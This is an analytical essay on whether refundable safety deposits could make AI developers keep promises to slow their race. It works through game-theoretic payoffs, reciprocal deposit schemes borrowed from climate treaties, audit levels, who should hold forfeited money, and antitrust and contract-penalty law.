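A deposit probably costs a company in a race more than the interest on it. Money held as a deposit can't buy computing power, which cost Anthropic almost $9 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to Prothom Alo. A $100 billion deposit is about eleven times that amount. Posting it might slow a company down even if it had broken no promises, and would give an advantage to a competitor that posted nothing.

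A developer could borrow the deposit or pay a bank to guarantee it. The threat of forfeiture still deters the developer if it must repay the lender. If an insurer absorbs the loss instead, only the prospect of higher premiums deters the developer from breaking its promise. Lenders would also charge for the risk that the developer cheats or fails, which raises k and narrows the window. Borrowing may be particularly expensive for OpenAI. According to Exame, it has no credit rating from the main agencies and was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. That is far less than the $83 billion in the illustration.

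A deposit is a weaker deterrent for an insolvent developer, even though the holder already has the money. When a developer's debts exceed its assets, any returned deposit goes to its creditors, leaving shareholders little or nothing. Managers acting for shareholders then have little reason to protect the deposit, and a reckless release might still rescue the company. A developer that has fallen far behind may therefore be the hardest to restrain.

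This danger is more remote than accounting figures alone would suggest. Anthropic's filing showed assets of $154.32 billion and liabilities of $146.68 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Debuts on Nasdaq With Record Valuation of 1.5 Trillion USD*. The difference is less than $8 billion, but investors thought the company was worth far more, so its shareholders would have a strong reason to cover a $25 billion loss to keep it in business. The incentive would fail only if that market value also collapsed.

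### When the winner outgrows the deposit

The gain from violation can grow over time, although it has been treated as fixed so far. A developer posts its deposit today and may be tempted to break its promise years later, when winning is worth much more. Patell and Guest call the general difficulty the power-shift problem. If the United States put money in escrow and then gained overwhelming power through AI, an initially enormous sum might come to seem trivial. A deposit large enough to matter then might be too large for any government to accept now.

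A deposit can also become too small as a company grows, even if the company does not gain overwhelming power. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent in a year, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), which implies revenue of about $1.2 billion for the first half of 2025. A deposit equal to that earlier revenue would have been 7 percent of the 2026 figure. In Han and colleagues' model, when the probability of disaster is 0.6, a tenfold increase in the prize raises the minimum deposit from 664 to about 6,664.

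Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, letting the deposit grow with the economy. For a company, this arrangement is weakest when the next payment falls due. Suppose a developer has posted 664, its gain from violation has risen to 6,664, and it must now add 6,000. If the only penalty for refusing is losing the first 664, it will refuse and race. Each payment must therefore be made before the gain from violation exceeds the deposit already posted, so somebody must predict how fast that gain will grow.

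A deposit of the developer's own shares would avoid this problem, since its value would rise with the company's. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a violator expects 60.96 per round and a compliant developer 51, so losing 16.3 percent of the company would cancel the gain. If the prize grew tenfold, the required stake would rise only to 16.6 percent. The stake has to be well above 6.6 percent because the shares become worthless in the 60 percent of cases that end in disaster. If violations had a 50 percent chance of detection, the stake would have to be about a third of the company. Shares require little cash, but shareholders might object to even a small chance of losing so much through a mistaken forfeiture.

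Patell and Guest also suggest depositing something that would stay scarce in a world with powerful AI, such as prized historical artifacts. This could work for a state that cares about its heritage, but a company would probably value an artifact only at its market price, which might not keep up with the profits from winning a race.

Computing power is a more promising deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and keep using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A company could do the same, and the financing cost would be low because the chips would remain in use. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which AI agents would deposit computing time or credits and forfeit them if they broke a contract.

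But a fixed stock of chips also becomes less important over time. In Gan's scenario, computing capacity doubles every six months, so chips that made up 20 percent of a lab's capacity would make up only 5 percent a year later. The promise would have to cover a constant share of the lab's capacity, and the holder would need to check that it did. Seizing chips also hurts a developer most while it is still racing, because after it has won, it may be able to buy replacements.

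Patell and Guest point out that a state could wait until it had recovered its assets and then break its promise. They suggest returning the assets only after a substantial period has passed since the state reached some threshold in AI development. For a company, a long wait adds to the financing cost. In the earlier example, where the gain from cheating was $1,000 million, V would have to exceed about $1,222 million if the deposit lasted five years and cost 10 percent a year.

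The power-shift argument is harder to answer for states than for companies. Patell and Guest worry that a state with overwhelming power could take its assets back by force, and might no longer care how other states treated it. A company that wins an AI race still has property and customers under a court's jurisdiction. It is also rich, so a contract could supplement the deposit with a claim on a percentage of the company's future profits. That claim would grow with those profits and require no cash in advance. It would be worth little if the company failed, and that is when a cash deposit is most useful.

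Such a claim depends on a court that can still enforce judgments against the winner. Patell and Guest note that the United States government might become more closely tied to AI companies. If the government came to rely on the winner's systems for defence, it might be reluctant to let a court take a large part of the company's profits.

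## Deposits that bind only if rivals also post them

In the race model, a deposit of 664 gets a developer to act safely only if its rival does too. A unilateral deposit binds its owner whatever the rival does, so it must be large enough to keep the owner acting safely even while a careless rival pulls ahead.

### Why developers would not go first

At a disaster probability of 0.6, a developer with an unsafe rival earns 30.8 per round by racing and 0.6 by being safe. It therefore gains 30.2 per round by racing, compared with 9.96 when its rival is safe. Over the race's 67 rounds, the gain totals about 2,013. The deposit must exceed this amount, which is 20 percent of the prize, or about $300 billion if the prize is Anthropic's valuation.

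If a developer posted such a deposit, its rival would know that the depositor would act safely, and would still earn more by racing. The depositor would get its money back, but it would earn 0.6 per round instead of the 30.8 it could have earned by racing too. With a deposit below 2,013, the depositor would do better to break its promise and lose the money. Posting leaves it worse off in both cases, so no self-interested developer in this version of the model would post a deposit.

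The conclusion changes if developers think haste is more dangerous. If they put the probability of disaster above about 0.67, each will choose to be safe as long as it is sure its rival will too. At 0.7, a deposit of a little over 1,500 from one developer would therefore be enough to make both safe. If developers care about their total earnings from a single race, one deposit can be enough once the probability reaches about 0.5. A unilateral deposit makes most sense for a developer that thinks its rivals are as worried as it is and only need reassurance.

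People inside the industry don't seem to expect such a response. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it thought that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

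Under a reciprocal deposit contract, a developer's deposit binds only if its rival also posts one. Suppose Alder and Birch are each to send the holder $25 million, and the holder immediately returns either developer's money if the other hasn't paid. The next table compares Alder's earnings under the two kinds of deposit, in millions of dollars.

| Alder's choice | Birch posts | Birch does not post |
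|---|---|---|
| Post a unilateral deposit | 60 | 10 |
| Post nothing, when deposits are unilateral | 80 | 30 |
| Post a reciprocal deposit | 60 | 30 |
| Post nothing, when deposits are reciprocal | 30 | 30 |

If Alder's deposit binds whether or not Birch posts one, Alder still faces the original dilemma. If each deposit binds only when both companies post, Alder earns $30 million more by posting when Birch also posts, and loses nothing by posting when Birch doesn't.

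### A refund if anyone stays out

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, proved that a deposit of this kind can work for any number of players. They had climate treaties in mind, because no authority stands above the countries that sign them. Their players can contribute to a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it, such as cleaner air.

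In the first stage, the players decide at the same time whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution, and everyone then learns who has paid. If anyone has not paid, the institution returns all the deposits and the players contribute whatever amount they like. If everyone has paid, the institution returns a player's deposit only if that player contributes the full agreed amount. In the published version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (2009), players get their deposits back as soon as they have contributed.

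Contributing one unit costs a player *a* and gives every player, including the contributor, a benefit *b*. Since *a* is greater than *b*, the contributor loses *a* − *b* on each unit, so without a deposit nobody contributes. A player that has promised to contribute *c* units saves (*a* − *b*)*c* by contributing nothing, so the deposit must exceed that amount.

Suppose there are five identical players with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.4 and an agreed contribution of 10. If all five contribute, each pays 10 and receives 0.4 × 50 = 20, a net gain of 10. A player that contributes nothing while the others pay gains 0.4 × 40 = 16, which is 6 more than if it had contributed. Losing a deposit of 7 would reduce that gain to 9, less than the 10 it gets by contributing, so it contributes. Giving a little less than promised doesn't help, because a player that is one unit short still loses the whole deposit.

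The proof works backwards from the second stage. If all five players have posted, each does better by contributing, whatever it expects the others to do. If anyone has stayed out, nobody contributes or gains anything. So when a player decides whether to post, it gains nothing either way if somebody else stays out, since any deposit it posts is returned. If the other four post, posting raises its gain from 0 to 10. Posting is therefore never worse than staying out.

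Deposits have to be larger in a race than this formula suggests. In the public goods example, a player saves 6 by breaking its promise whether or not the others keep theirs. In the race, a developer gains 664 by cheating if its rival is safe, but 2,013 if its rival is cheating too. If both developers post reciprocal deposits of 1,000, both being safe is an equilibrium, but so is both cheating, because a developer that expects its rival to cheat gains 2,013 by cheating too and forfeits only 1,000. Only deposits above 2,013 rule out the second equilibrium. Two developers could rationally post reciprocal deposits that large, since each would earn 51 per round instead of 30.8.

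### Why nobody may post

Gerber and Wichardt also found equilibria in which nobody contributes. If two or more players don't post a deposit, none of them can change the result by posting alone, so none has a reason to post. As long as posting is free, they have no reason not to post either.

Suppose the institution keeps a small share of every deposit to cover its costs. A player that expects someone else to stay out would now lose this fee by posting, so it stays out as well. The only two equilibria left are that everyone posts or that nobody does.

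With a deposit of 7 and a fee of 2 percent, posting costs 0.14 and brings a gain of 10 if the other four players also post. Posting is worthwhile if the player thinks the chance that all four will post is above 1.4 percent. If the four decide independently, each needs to be only about 34 percent likely to post. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the fee could be much higher, because the developer might have to raise billions of dollars before knowing whether the agreement would take effect. The holder could reduce this cost by collecting signed pledges and asking for the money only once it had all of them.

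Players must also afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time. Gerber and Wichardt calculate that a player with wealth *e* can promise a contribution of at most *e*/(2*a* − *b*). In the example, a player needs wealth of 16 to promise a contribution of 10, because the deposit takes another 6. A player with wealth of 12 could promise only 7.5.

They solve this by dividing the task into instalments and returning the deposits after each one, so players can reuse the money. If the five players contributed 2 at a time, each would need a deposit of just over 1.2, and a player with 12 could complete all five instalments.

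This would suit some safety promises. If Alder and Birch renewed their deposits every month and could see what the other had done, a developer that cheated would gain only a month's head start before its rival began to race too, so the deposit would have to cover only that month's advantage. But a developer within a month of release could win the race before the next renewal. It could also decline to renew its deposit and race without breaking any promise.

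*A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* proposes that countries pay a deposit when they ratify a treaty and add to it every year until the period covered by their emissions targets begins. Each country would therefore have its full deposit at stake before its targets took effect. Countries that met their targets would get all of it back at the end of the period. AI developers could do the same if they finished paying before any of them came close to winning.

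### Agreements that don't need everyone

If every player must post a deposit, a single refusal can stop the agreement. The agreement can instead take effect once a minimum number have joined. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, analysed deposits when only some players join, along with the effects of imperfect monitoring, uncertainty and reputation. He sought penalties that would deter violations and that someone would be willing to impose, and found deposits promising on both counts.

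In the five-player example, partial participation changes which players would want to be members, but not the size of the deposit, because each member still saves 6 by breaking its promise.

| Members required | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Combined gain of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | No outsiders | 50 |

If the agreement needs only three members and already has them, a fourth player would gain 6 by joining and 12 by staying out, so membership stops at three. Each of the five players would prefer to be one of the two outsiders, so they may all wait for others to post. Groups in laboratory experiments have also done much better with deposits when the agreement required everyone to join.

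McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists often call a treaty "self-enforcing" when its membership is stable, even though its members may not do what they promised. A deposit helps with compliance, but it gives an outsider no reason to join unless the agreement depends on everyone joining.

### Outsiders that can win

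The outsiders in this example take advantage of the members, but the members still gain, whereas in a race an outsider can take the prize. Han and colleagues calculated payoffs for only two developers, but their rules for dividing income and the prize can also apply to three. At a disaster probability of 0.6, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Outcome | Each safe developer | Each racing developer |
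|---|---|---|
| All three are safe | 33.7 | None racing |
| Two are safe and one races | 0.1 | 60.7 |
| All three race | None safe | 20.5 |

If deposits bound only two of the three developers, those two would earn 0.1 per round, compared with 20.5 without an agreement. This assumes that they gain nothing if the outsider suffers a disaster. If they could then carry on and win the prize themselves, an outsider would be less of a threat.

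A head start would also protect an agreement's members. A developer that cuts corners finishes in 67 rounds, and a safe developer completes two thirds of the work in that time. Members that had already done more than a third of the work when the outsider started would therefore win at the safe pace. The agreement needs to include only the rivals that could overtake its members.

Developers may find it hard to agree on which rivals must post deposits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, responded without endorsing the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous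 product. If a deposit agreement required Meta to take part and it refused, the holder would have to return everyone's money. If the agreement went ahead without Meta, the four labs would have to be confident of staying ahead.

A company with a veto might also demand payment for joining. In the five-player example, the other four gain 40 in total if the last player posts, so that player could demand a large share of the gain. Gerber and Wichardt avoid this problem by having everyone decide at the same time, but real companies would negotiate first. The veto can still be useful if a developer has good reason to think the danger is low and the agreement would only delay valuable products.

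Another difficulty is that the mechanism assumes a fixed set of players. A new or existing company outside the agreement could catch up while the members kept to a slower pace. To protect the members, the contract could require the holder to return the deposits if a non-member's model passed a stated level of capability. But a member could then escape its promise by helping an outsider reach that level, for example by selling it computing power. And if the outsider kept its best model secret, the members would get their deposits back too late.

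Foreign developers could in principle take part, since the deposit holder needs no legal power over a company to keep money it has already paid. But the company would have to trust the holder, and its government might order it to race regardless of the deposit. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed coordinating developers in democratic countries first, then trying to include other governments, which would be harder. Deposits in that first phase would exclude Chinese developers, so members could slow down only as far as their lead over those developers allowed.

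### Benefits reserved for members

An agreement can attract outsiders by offering something only members receive. When four of the five players in the public goods example have joined, the fifth gains 16 by staying out and 10 by joining, so it would join for a private benefit worth more than 6. In the three-developer race, the benefit would have to exceed 27 per round. All three developers together earn only 4 per round from their existing products, so shared test results or cheaper insurance would hardly be enough. Access to computing power or data might be enough, because it could change which developer wins.

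Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes that a body outside the race arrange deals in which labs share computing power, data and some technical discoveries. The body would charge a fee to match the extra danger from faster development, like a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others. It would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

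Suppose a deal between two labs worth 100 each would raise the value of both by 10 percent, or 20 in total. If the matchmaker charges 6 in total, each lab gains 7. If arranging the deal themselves would cost 8, each would gain only 6, so they use the matchmaker. Once they know each other, they might make the next deal directly to save 3 each. Kapelko proposes excluding labs that do this from future deals. With one deal a year, and each year's gains worth 90 percent as much as the previous year's, exclusion would cost a lab 63 in future gains.

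Labs in this scheme don't post deposits or promise to slow down, although a deposit could be a condition of membership. The deals speed up the race, so any benefit depends on the research that the fees pay for. Kapelko finds that arranging more deals can't make the scheme work if too much of this research also makes AI more capable. Exclusion is also a weak threat against a lab that is about to win and will soon need no partners.

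### The competition-law risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development in the same way, as an agreement to limit output. A company that pauses on its own takes little legal risk because it has made no agreement with its rivals. The notifications, checks and penalties that would make a joint pause work would also help prove that an agreement existed.

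Developers could probably post unilateral deposits lawfully, but they have little reason to. Reciprocal deposits make more commercial sense but could carry more legal risk, because the contract would name the competitors, describe how they had agreed to restrain themselves and set a financial penalty for breaking the agreement.

Separate contracts might reduce the risk. Felstead discusses a joint pause in which each lab contracts separately with a shared auditor. He considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output. Separate deposit contracts with a single holder would have the same problem if each took effect only when rivals had signed theirs.

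A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects restraints that are part of a legitimate collaboration.

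On September 18, 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow development. According to Huamani, the complaint relies on public statements, including supportive replies by the other companies' leaders to an essay by Amodei. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A signed deposit contract would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than a few public replies.

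Amodei has asked for government mediation or a waiver of the competition rules for some kinds of coordination. OpenAI believes it can work with Anthropic and Google on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining an exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports both remarks, says that coordinating the pace of development is harder to defend than sharing information about threats.

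In February 2026 the two agencies began a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many favoured guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a proposed arrangement. Developers could submit a draft deposit contract for review before paying anything. But a favourable letter would not prevent lawsuits by customers, who can claim triple damages, or by state attorneys general.

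Congress could offer firmer protection. An existing law limits damages for joint research and requires courts to assess it under the rule of reason, but the law excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) suggests amending the law to allow temporary restrictions in response to specific dangers.

According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion for agreeing not to exceed the legal requirements when they worked together on emissions technology. AI developers could face a similar charge if they treated the standard in a deposit contract as the most any of them would do for safety.

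The wording of the promise could make a large difference to how easily it can be defended in court. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement to slow development collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A deposit that secures the completion of a particular test is closer to the second kind than a deposit that secures a release date or a limit on training. But the promise that is easier to defend may do less to reduce the danger, because labs that spend more on safety may also speed up, as they do in Gan's model.

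## Who holds the deposit and who decides that it is lost

Suppose that, to limit the legal risk, Alder and Birch promise only that neither will release a new model until an outside evaluator has finished testing it. Each sends $25 million to a holder. If all goes well, the evaluator tests Alder's model for two months and signs a report, Alder releases the model, and the holder returns the money. If Alder releases the model early, somebody has to notice, and somebody has to rule that Alder broke its promise. The holder then has to withhold the money, even if Alder sues to get it back.

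### Acts, states and outcomes

Alder's promise to wait for an evaluation is about an act. Alder could instead promise a state of affairs, such as security that meets a certain standard, or an outcome, such as its model causing no serious incident.

| Promise | Example | How an outsider can check it | How far Alder controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | An evaluator signs its report before release | Compare two dates and confirm which model the evaluator tested | Almost fully, apart from the evaluator's speed |
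| State | Protection of the model's weights meets a named standard | Inspect a sample of systems, and keep inspecting as they change | Largely, though attackers may find unknown weaknesses |
| Outcome | The model causes no serious incident in its first year | Wait, then establish what caused any harm | Partly, since users, criminals and luck also matter |

Outcomes make poor triggers for forfeiture, although the public cares most about them. Suppose a careful developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious incident within a year and a careless one has a 6 percent chance. Carelessness raises the chance of forfeiture by only 4 percentage points, so the deposit would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh Alder's $20 million gain from skipping the test. A careful developer would still have a 2 percent chance of losing it all.

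A promise about an act is much easier to enforce, but Alder can keep it without making its model any safer. It could commission a shallow evaluation, or a thorough one whose warnings it ignores. The contract could forbid release if the evaluator finds a named dangerous capability, though Alder would then have more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Promises about states address the danger more directly, but security that meets the standard during an inspection may fall below it a week later.

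### How wording can empty a deposit

An unclear definition of "release" can cause problems before the evaluation begins. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers rarely operate a single model. They also run previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal models, some of which have wider permissions than the public product. If "release" means sale to the general public, Alder could supply the model to its fifty largest customers during the two months of testing and still get its deposit back. It could also use the model to speed up its own research, which might help it more in a race than early sales.

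Alder can also change its product after the evaluation, so the contract would need to list which changes require a new one. Adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending requests to a different model can make the product more dangerous even if the weights stay the same. Alder could hardly maintain its product if every change required a new evaluation, but if only new weights did, it could submit a heavily restricted version and remove the restrictions the day after release.

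A deposit contract would have to define a "complete" evaluation by setting a minimum period, the kinds of access and the tests. Otherwise, two days of testing with limited access could count as complete. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with greater access usually worked under private contracts, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

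The easiest way for Alder to avoid losing its deposit is to change what it promised. If the contract requires only the evaluation described in "Alder's safety policy", and Alder may amend that policy, Alder can cut the evaluation from two months to two weeks and keep its deposit. Auditors might not object, since they judge a company partly by its own stated policies. AI developers have rewritten such policies before, so the contract should include a dated copy and require Birch's consent to any amendment. It would still need a way to replace obsolete tests, perhaps through an independent panel.

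Vague wording can also harm an honest developer. If Alder promises "adequate" testing, it may lose its money even though it tested well. It may also keep the money after testing poorly, and both errors weaken the deposit.

### What outsiders can and cannot check

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At higher levels, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word.

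| Level of assurance | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| Moderate | At least months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
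| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Anyone can see when Alder puts a model on public sale. It is harder to confirm that the evaluator did its work properly and that the model on sale is the one it tested, which requires moderate assurance. At that level, auditors could confirm that staff had followed the release procedure for a particular model and compare statistical signatures of the tested and released versions. If Alder also promised not to use the model internally before the evaluation, auditors would have to look for systems the company had not disclosed, which requires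 high assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest levels infeasible, but thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle. In the earlier example of a violation worth $1 billion, raising the detection rate from 50 to 90 percent would reduce the minimum deposit from about $2.2 billion to $1.2 billion. With financing at 10 percent, the developer would save about $105 million, far more than even the most thorough audit is likely to cost. But these detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured how many violations such audits would catch. The limits in the table are expert judgements, several from people who work for organisations that evaluate AI models.

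### Who declares a violation

An evaluator that Alder chooses and pays has a reason to please Alder. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the high level of assurance.

The evaluator also gains power over Alder, because every week it spends on its report delays a valuable product. A deadline would protect Alder from a slow evaluator, but Alder could then use up the evaluator's time by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, and that independent mediators quickly settle disputes about access. A deposit contract could also extend the deadline by any time lost to an unjustified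 refusal.

Some good auditing practices don't suit a deposit. Auditors often let a company fix problems before they publish their findings, which makes sense if the aim is to improve safety. But if Alder releases a model early and then withdraws it when the auditor objects, it may already have signed up customers who would otherwise have gone to Birch. The contract should treat the early release as a violation whatever Alder does afterwards.

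Separating the roles of evaluator, arbitrator and holder would protect Alder against a mistake by any one of them, but it would also give a violator more chances to keep its deposit. If each of the three independently does its job in 90 percent of real violations, Alder would lose its deposit in only about 73 percent of them. The deposit would then have to be more than $27 million for the expected loss to outweigh a $20 million gain, so Alder's $25 million would be too small.

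### The holder's temptations

If the holder could keep forfeited deposits, it would have a strong reason to find violations. A holder that charged 1 percent a year would earn $250,000 a year from Alder's deposit, but would gain $25 million by declaring it forfeited. A holder that gets only the fee has a reason to overlook violations, because a developer that has just lost its deposit is unlikely to use that holder again. It therefore makes sense to leave the decision to someone else and give the holder nothing from a forfeiture.

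The holder may also want to forgive Alder for better reasons. By the time the holder has to act, the early release has already happened, and taking the money won't undo it. If forfeiture would force Alder to dismiss its safety staff or shut down a service that hospitals depend on, employees, customers and the government might all ask for mercy. Like Alder's original promise, the threat of forfeiture is therefore credible only if someone would still want to carry it out when the time came. If Alder expects the holder to give in, the deposit will not deter an early release.

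A larger deposit can make this problem worse, because its loss would do more damage. The contract could deny the holder any power to forgive, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. The restriction is much more likely to last if someone has both the right to object to a change and a reason to do so.

### Who should receive forfeited money

Birch would be such a person if it received the money. It would have reason to watch Alder closely and to sue a holder that was too lenient. Alder would also find it hard to buy Birch's consent to an early release. If Alder alone skips the test, it gains $20 million and Birch loses $50 million, so no price would suit both.

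However, a rival should collect the deposit only if it has kept its own promise. Otherwise, two developers that both skipped the test would swap deposits, so they could agree to cheat together at no cost. The condition prevents this and also helps a cautious developer. If Alder skips the test, Birch now earns $35 million by testing, including Alder's deposit, and $30 million by skipping, even if Birch has posted no deposit itself.

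But the 25 million would also give Birch a reason to accuse Alder falsely. The investor in Abramowicz and Ayres's proposal, who buys the right to any forfeiture in advance, would have similar incentives to investigate and to accuse falsely. And if Alder and Birch both came to believe they would gain from haste, they could release each other from their promises, even though the public would bear much of the danger.

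A charity has less reason to pursue Alder than a competitor does, and probably less ability to investigate it. Alder's managers might also care about the charity's work. If they valued each dollar it received at 30 cents, losing $25 million to it would feel like losing $17.5 million, which is less than Alder gains by cheating. The charity should therefore do work that the developer doesn't care about.

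A government can compel evidence, and an extra $25 million would matter so little to its budget that it has little financial reason to invent a violation. But it might waive the forfeiture for a company that it wanted to win the race. Destroying the forfeited money would prevent anyone from profiting from a false finding, but it would also remove any financial reason to pursue real violations. It may work best to give compliant rivals enough of the money to make monitoring worthwhile and send the rest to a recipient outside the industry.

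### The rule against contractual penalties

Even if the evaluator, arbitrator and holder all do their jobs, a court may order the holder to give the money back. English and American courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty, broadly a sum that is excessive compared with the interest it protects. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the leading English authority, traces the rule to bonds that closely resembled the safety deposit, under which a person owed a fixed sum unless he performed some other duty. By the early sixteenth century, people commonly used these bonds to secure promises, often for sums much larger than the loss a breach would cause. Judges eventually allowed the holder of the bond to recover only his actual loss, with interest and costs.

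Under the modern English test, a sum due on breach is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it can't be a wish to punish. In a 1915 case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, a tyre manufacturer could collect £5 for every item a dealer sold below the list price. The manufacturer lost nothing directly on such a sale, but the court upheld the charge because undercutting could damage the manufacturer's whole distribution system.

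If a term is a penalty, it is wholly unenforceable, and the innocent party can claim only ordinary damages. The rule can apply even if the party that broke the contract had already paid the money. This weakens one of the main advantages of a deposit, because a holder that already has Alder's $25 million might still have to defend its right to keep it.

A contract that includes Birch is probably easier to defend than one between Alder and the holder alone, because a neutral holder has no stake in whether Alder tests its model. Birch loses $50 million if it tests and Alder does not, so a deposit of $25 million looks modest. But if the holder catches only a quarter of violations, the deposit must exceed $80 million to deter Alder, which is well above Birch's loss. Weak monitoring therefore adds to the legal risk as well as the expense. Naming rivals in the contract also increases the antitrust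 risk.

English courts may be fairly receptive to such a contract. They start from a strong presumption that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate, according to Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015). Two large AI companies should qualify as such parties.

American courts ask whether the sum is a reasonable estimate of the probable harm. LexPlug's *City of Rye v. Public Service Mutual Insurance* summarises a dispute with property developers who had promised to finish six buildings by April 1971 or pay $200 a day, up to $100,000. Mortgages became hard to get, and after more than 500 days the city demanded the full amount. The trial court refused to award it without a trial. According to Casebriefs, the case establishes that a penalty or forfeiture is unenforceable without statutory authority, but courts will uphold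 a reasonable estimate when the harm is hard to measure. A legislature could therefore make safety deposits much more secure by authorising them.

A court may treat a sum as a penalty even if the contract calls it an estimate of loss. In the US Supreme Court case *Bignall v. Gould*, the parties to a $10,000 bond called the sum "liquidated damages", the usual term for an agreed estimate of loss. The bond secured a man's release from debts that ranged from $10 to $8,000. His creditors did not release him in time, but he escaped the debts through bankruptcy soon afterwards. The court held that the $10,000 was a penalty and allowed him only nominal damages. English courts are also more suspicious of a single sum that covers both minor and serious breaches. This could make Gerber and Wichardt's mechanism hard to enforce, because a player who falls slightly short loses the whole deposit. A scale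 that took less for releasing a model a day early than for skipping the evaluation would be easier to defend, though each amount would still have to exceed the gain from the violation.

The English rule applies only to payments for a breach, so a lawyer might try to avoid it with a contract in which Alder never promises to wait and agrees only to give up $25 million if it releases early. That might not work, because judges look at the substance of an agreement rather than its label. Such a contract would also allow Alder to release early if it was willing to lose the deposit.

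### Which asset, and when to return it

Cash is the simplest deposit to hold, because its value is clear and the recipient can use it at once. Alder's shares are more awkward. News of a violation could lower their price, so anyone due to receive them might prefer to keep the violation quiet. If Birch received them, it would own part of its competitor and profit from Alder's success. The contract could require the holder to sell the shares and pay out the cash, though a forced sale might bring a poor price. Shares and chips also carry a legal risk, because English courts can sometimes relieve a party from losing property if late performance and compensation would still achieve the contract's purpose. Alder might release the model, complete the evaluation afterwards and ask a court to return what it had pledged.

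The right return date depends on what the developer promised. If the deposit covers a single release, Alder has kept its promise once it has waited for the evaluation, and the holder needs only a few more months to check for secret early sales. If Alder promises to test every future model, it can wait for its refund and then stop testing. The late return date that Patell and Guest suggest for states would also give a state's adversaries time to negotiate or catch up.

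If Alder housed chips abroad and kept using them, they would need no return date. But the host country might want them for itself, which would put it in the same position as a holder that profits from forfeiture. An independent arbitrator would still have to decide whether Alder had broken its promise.

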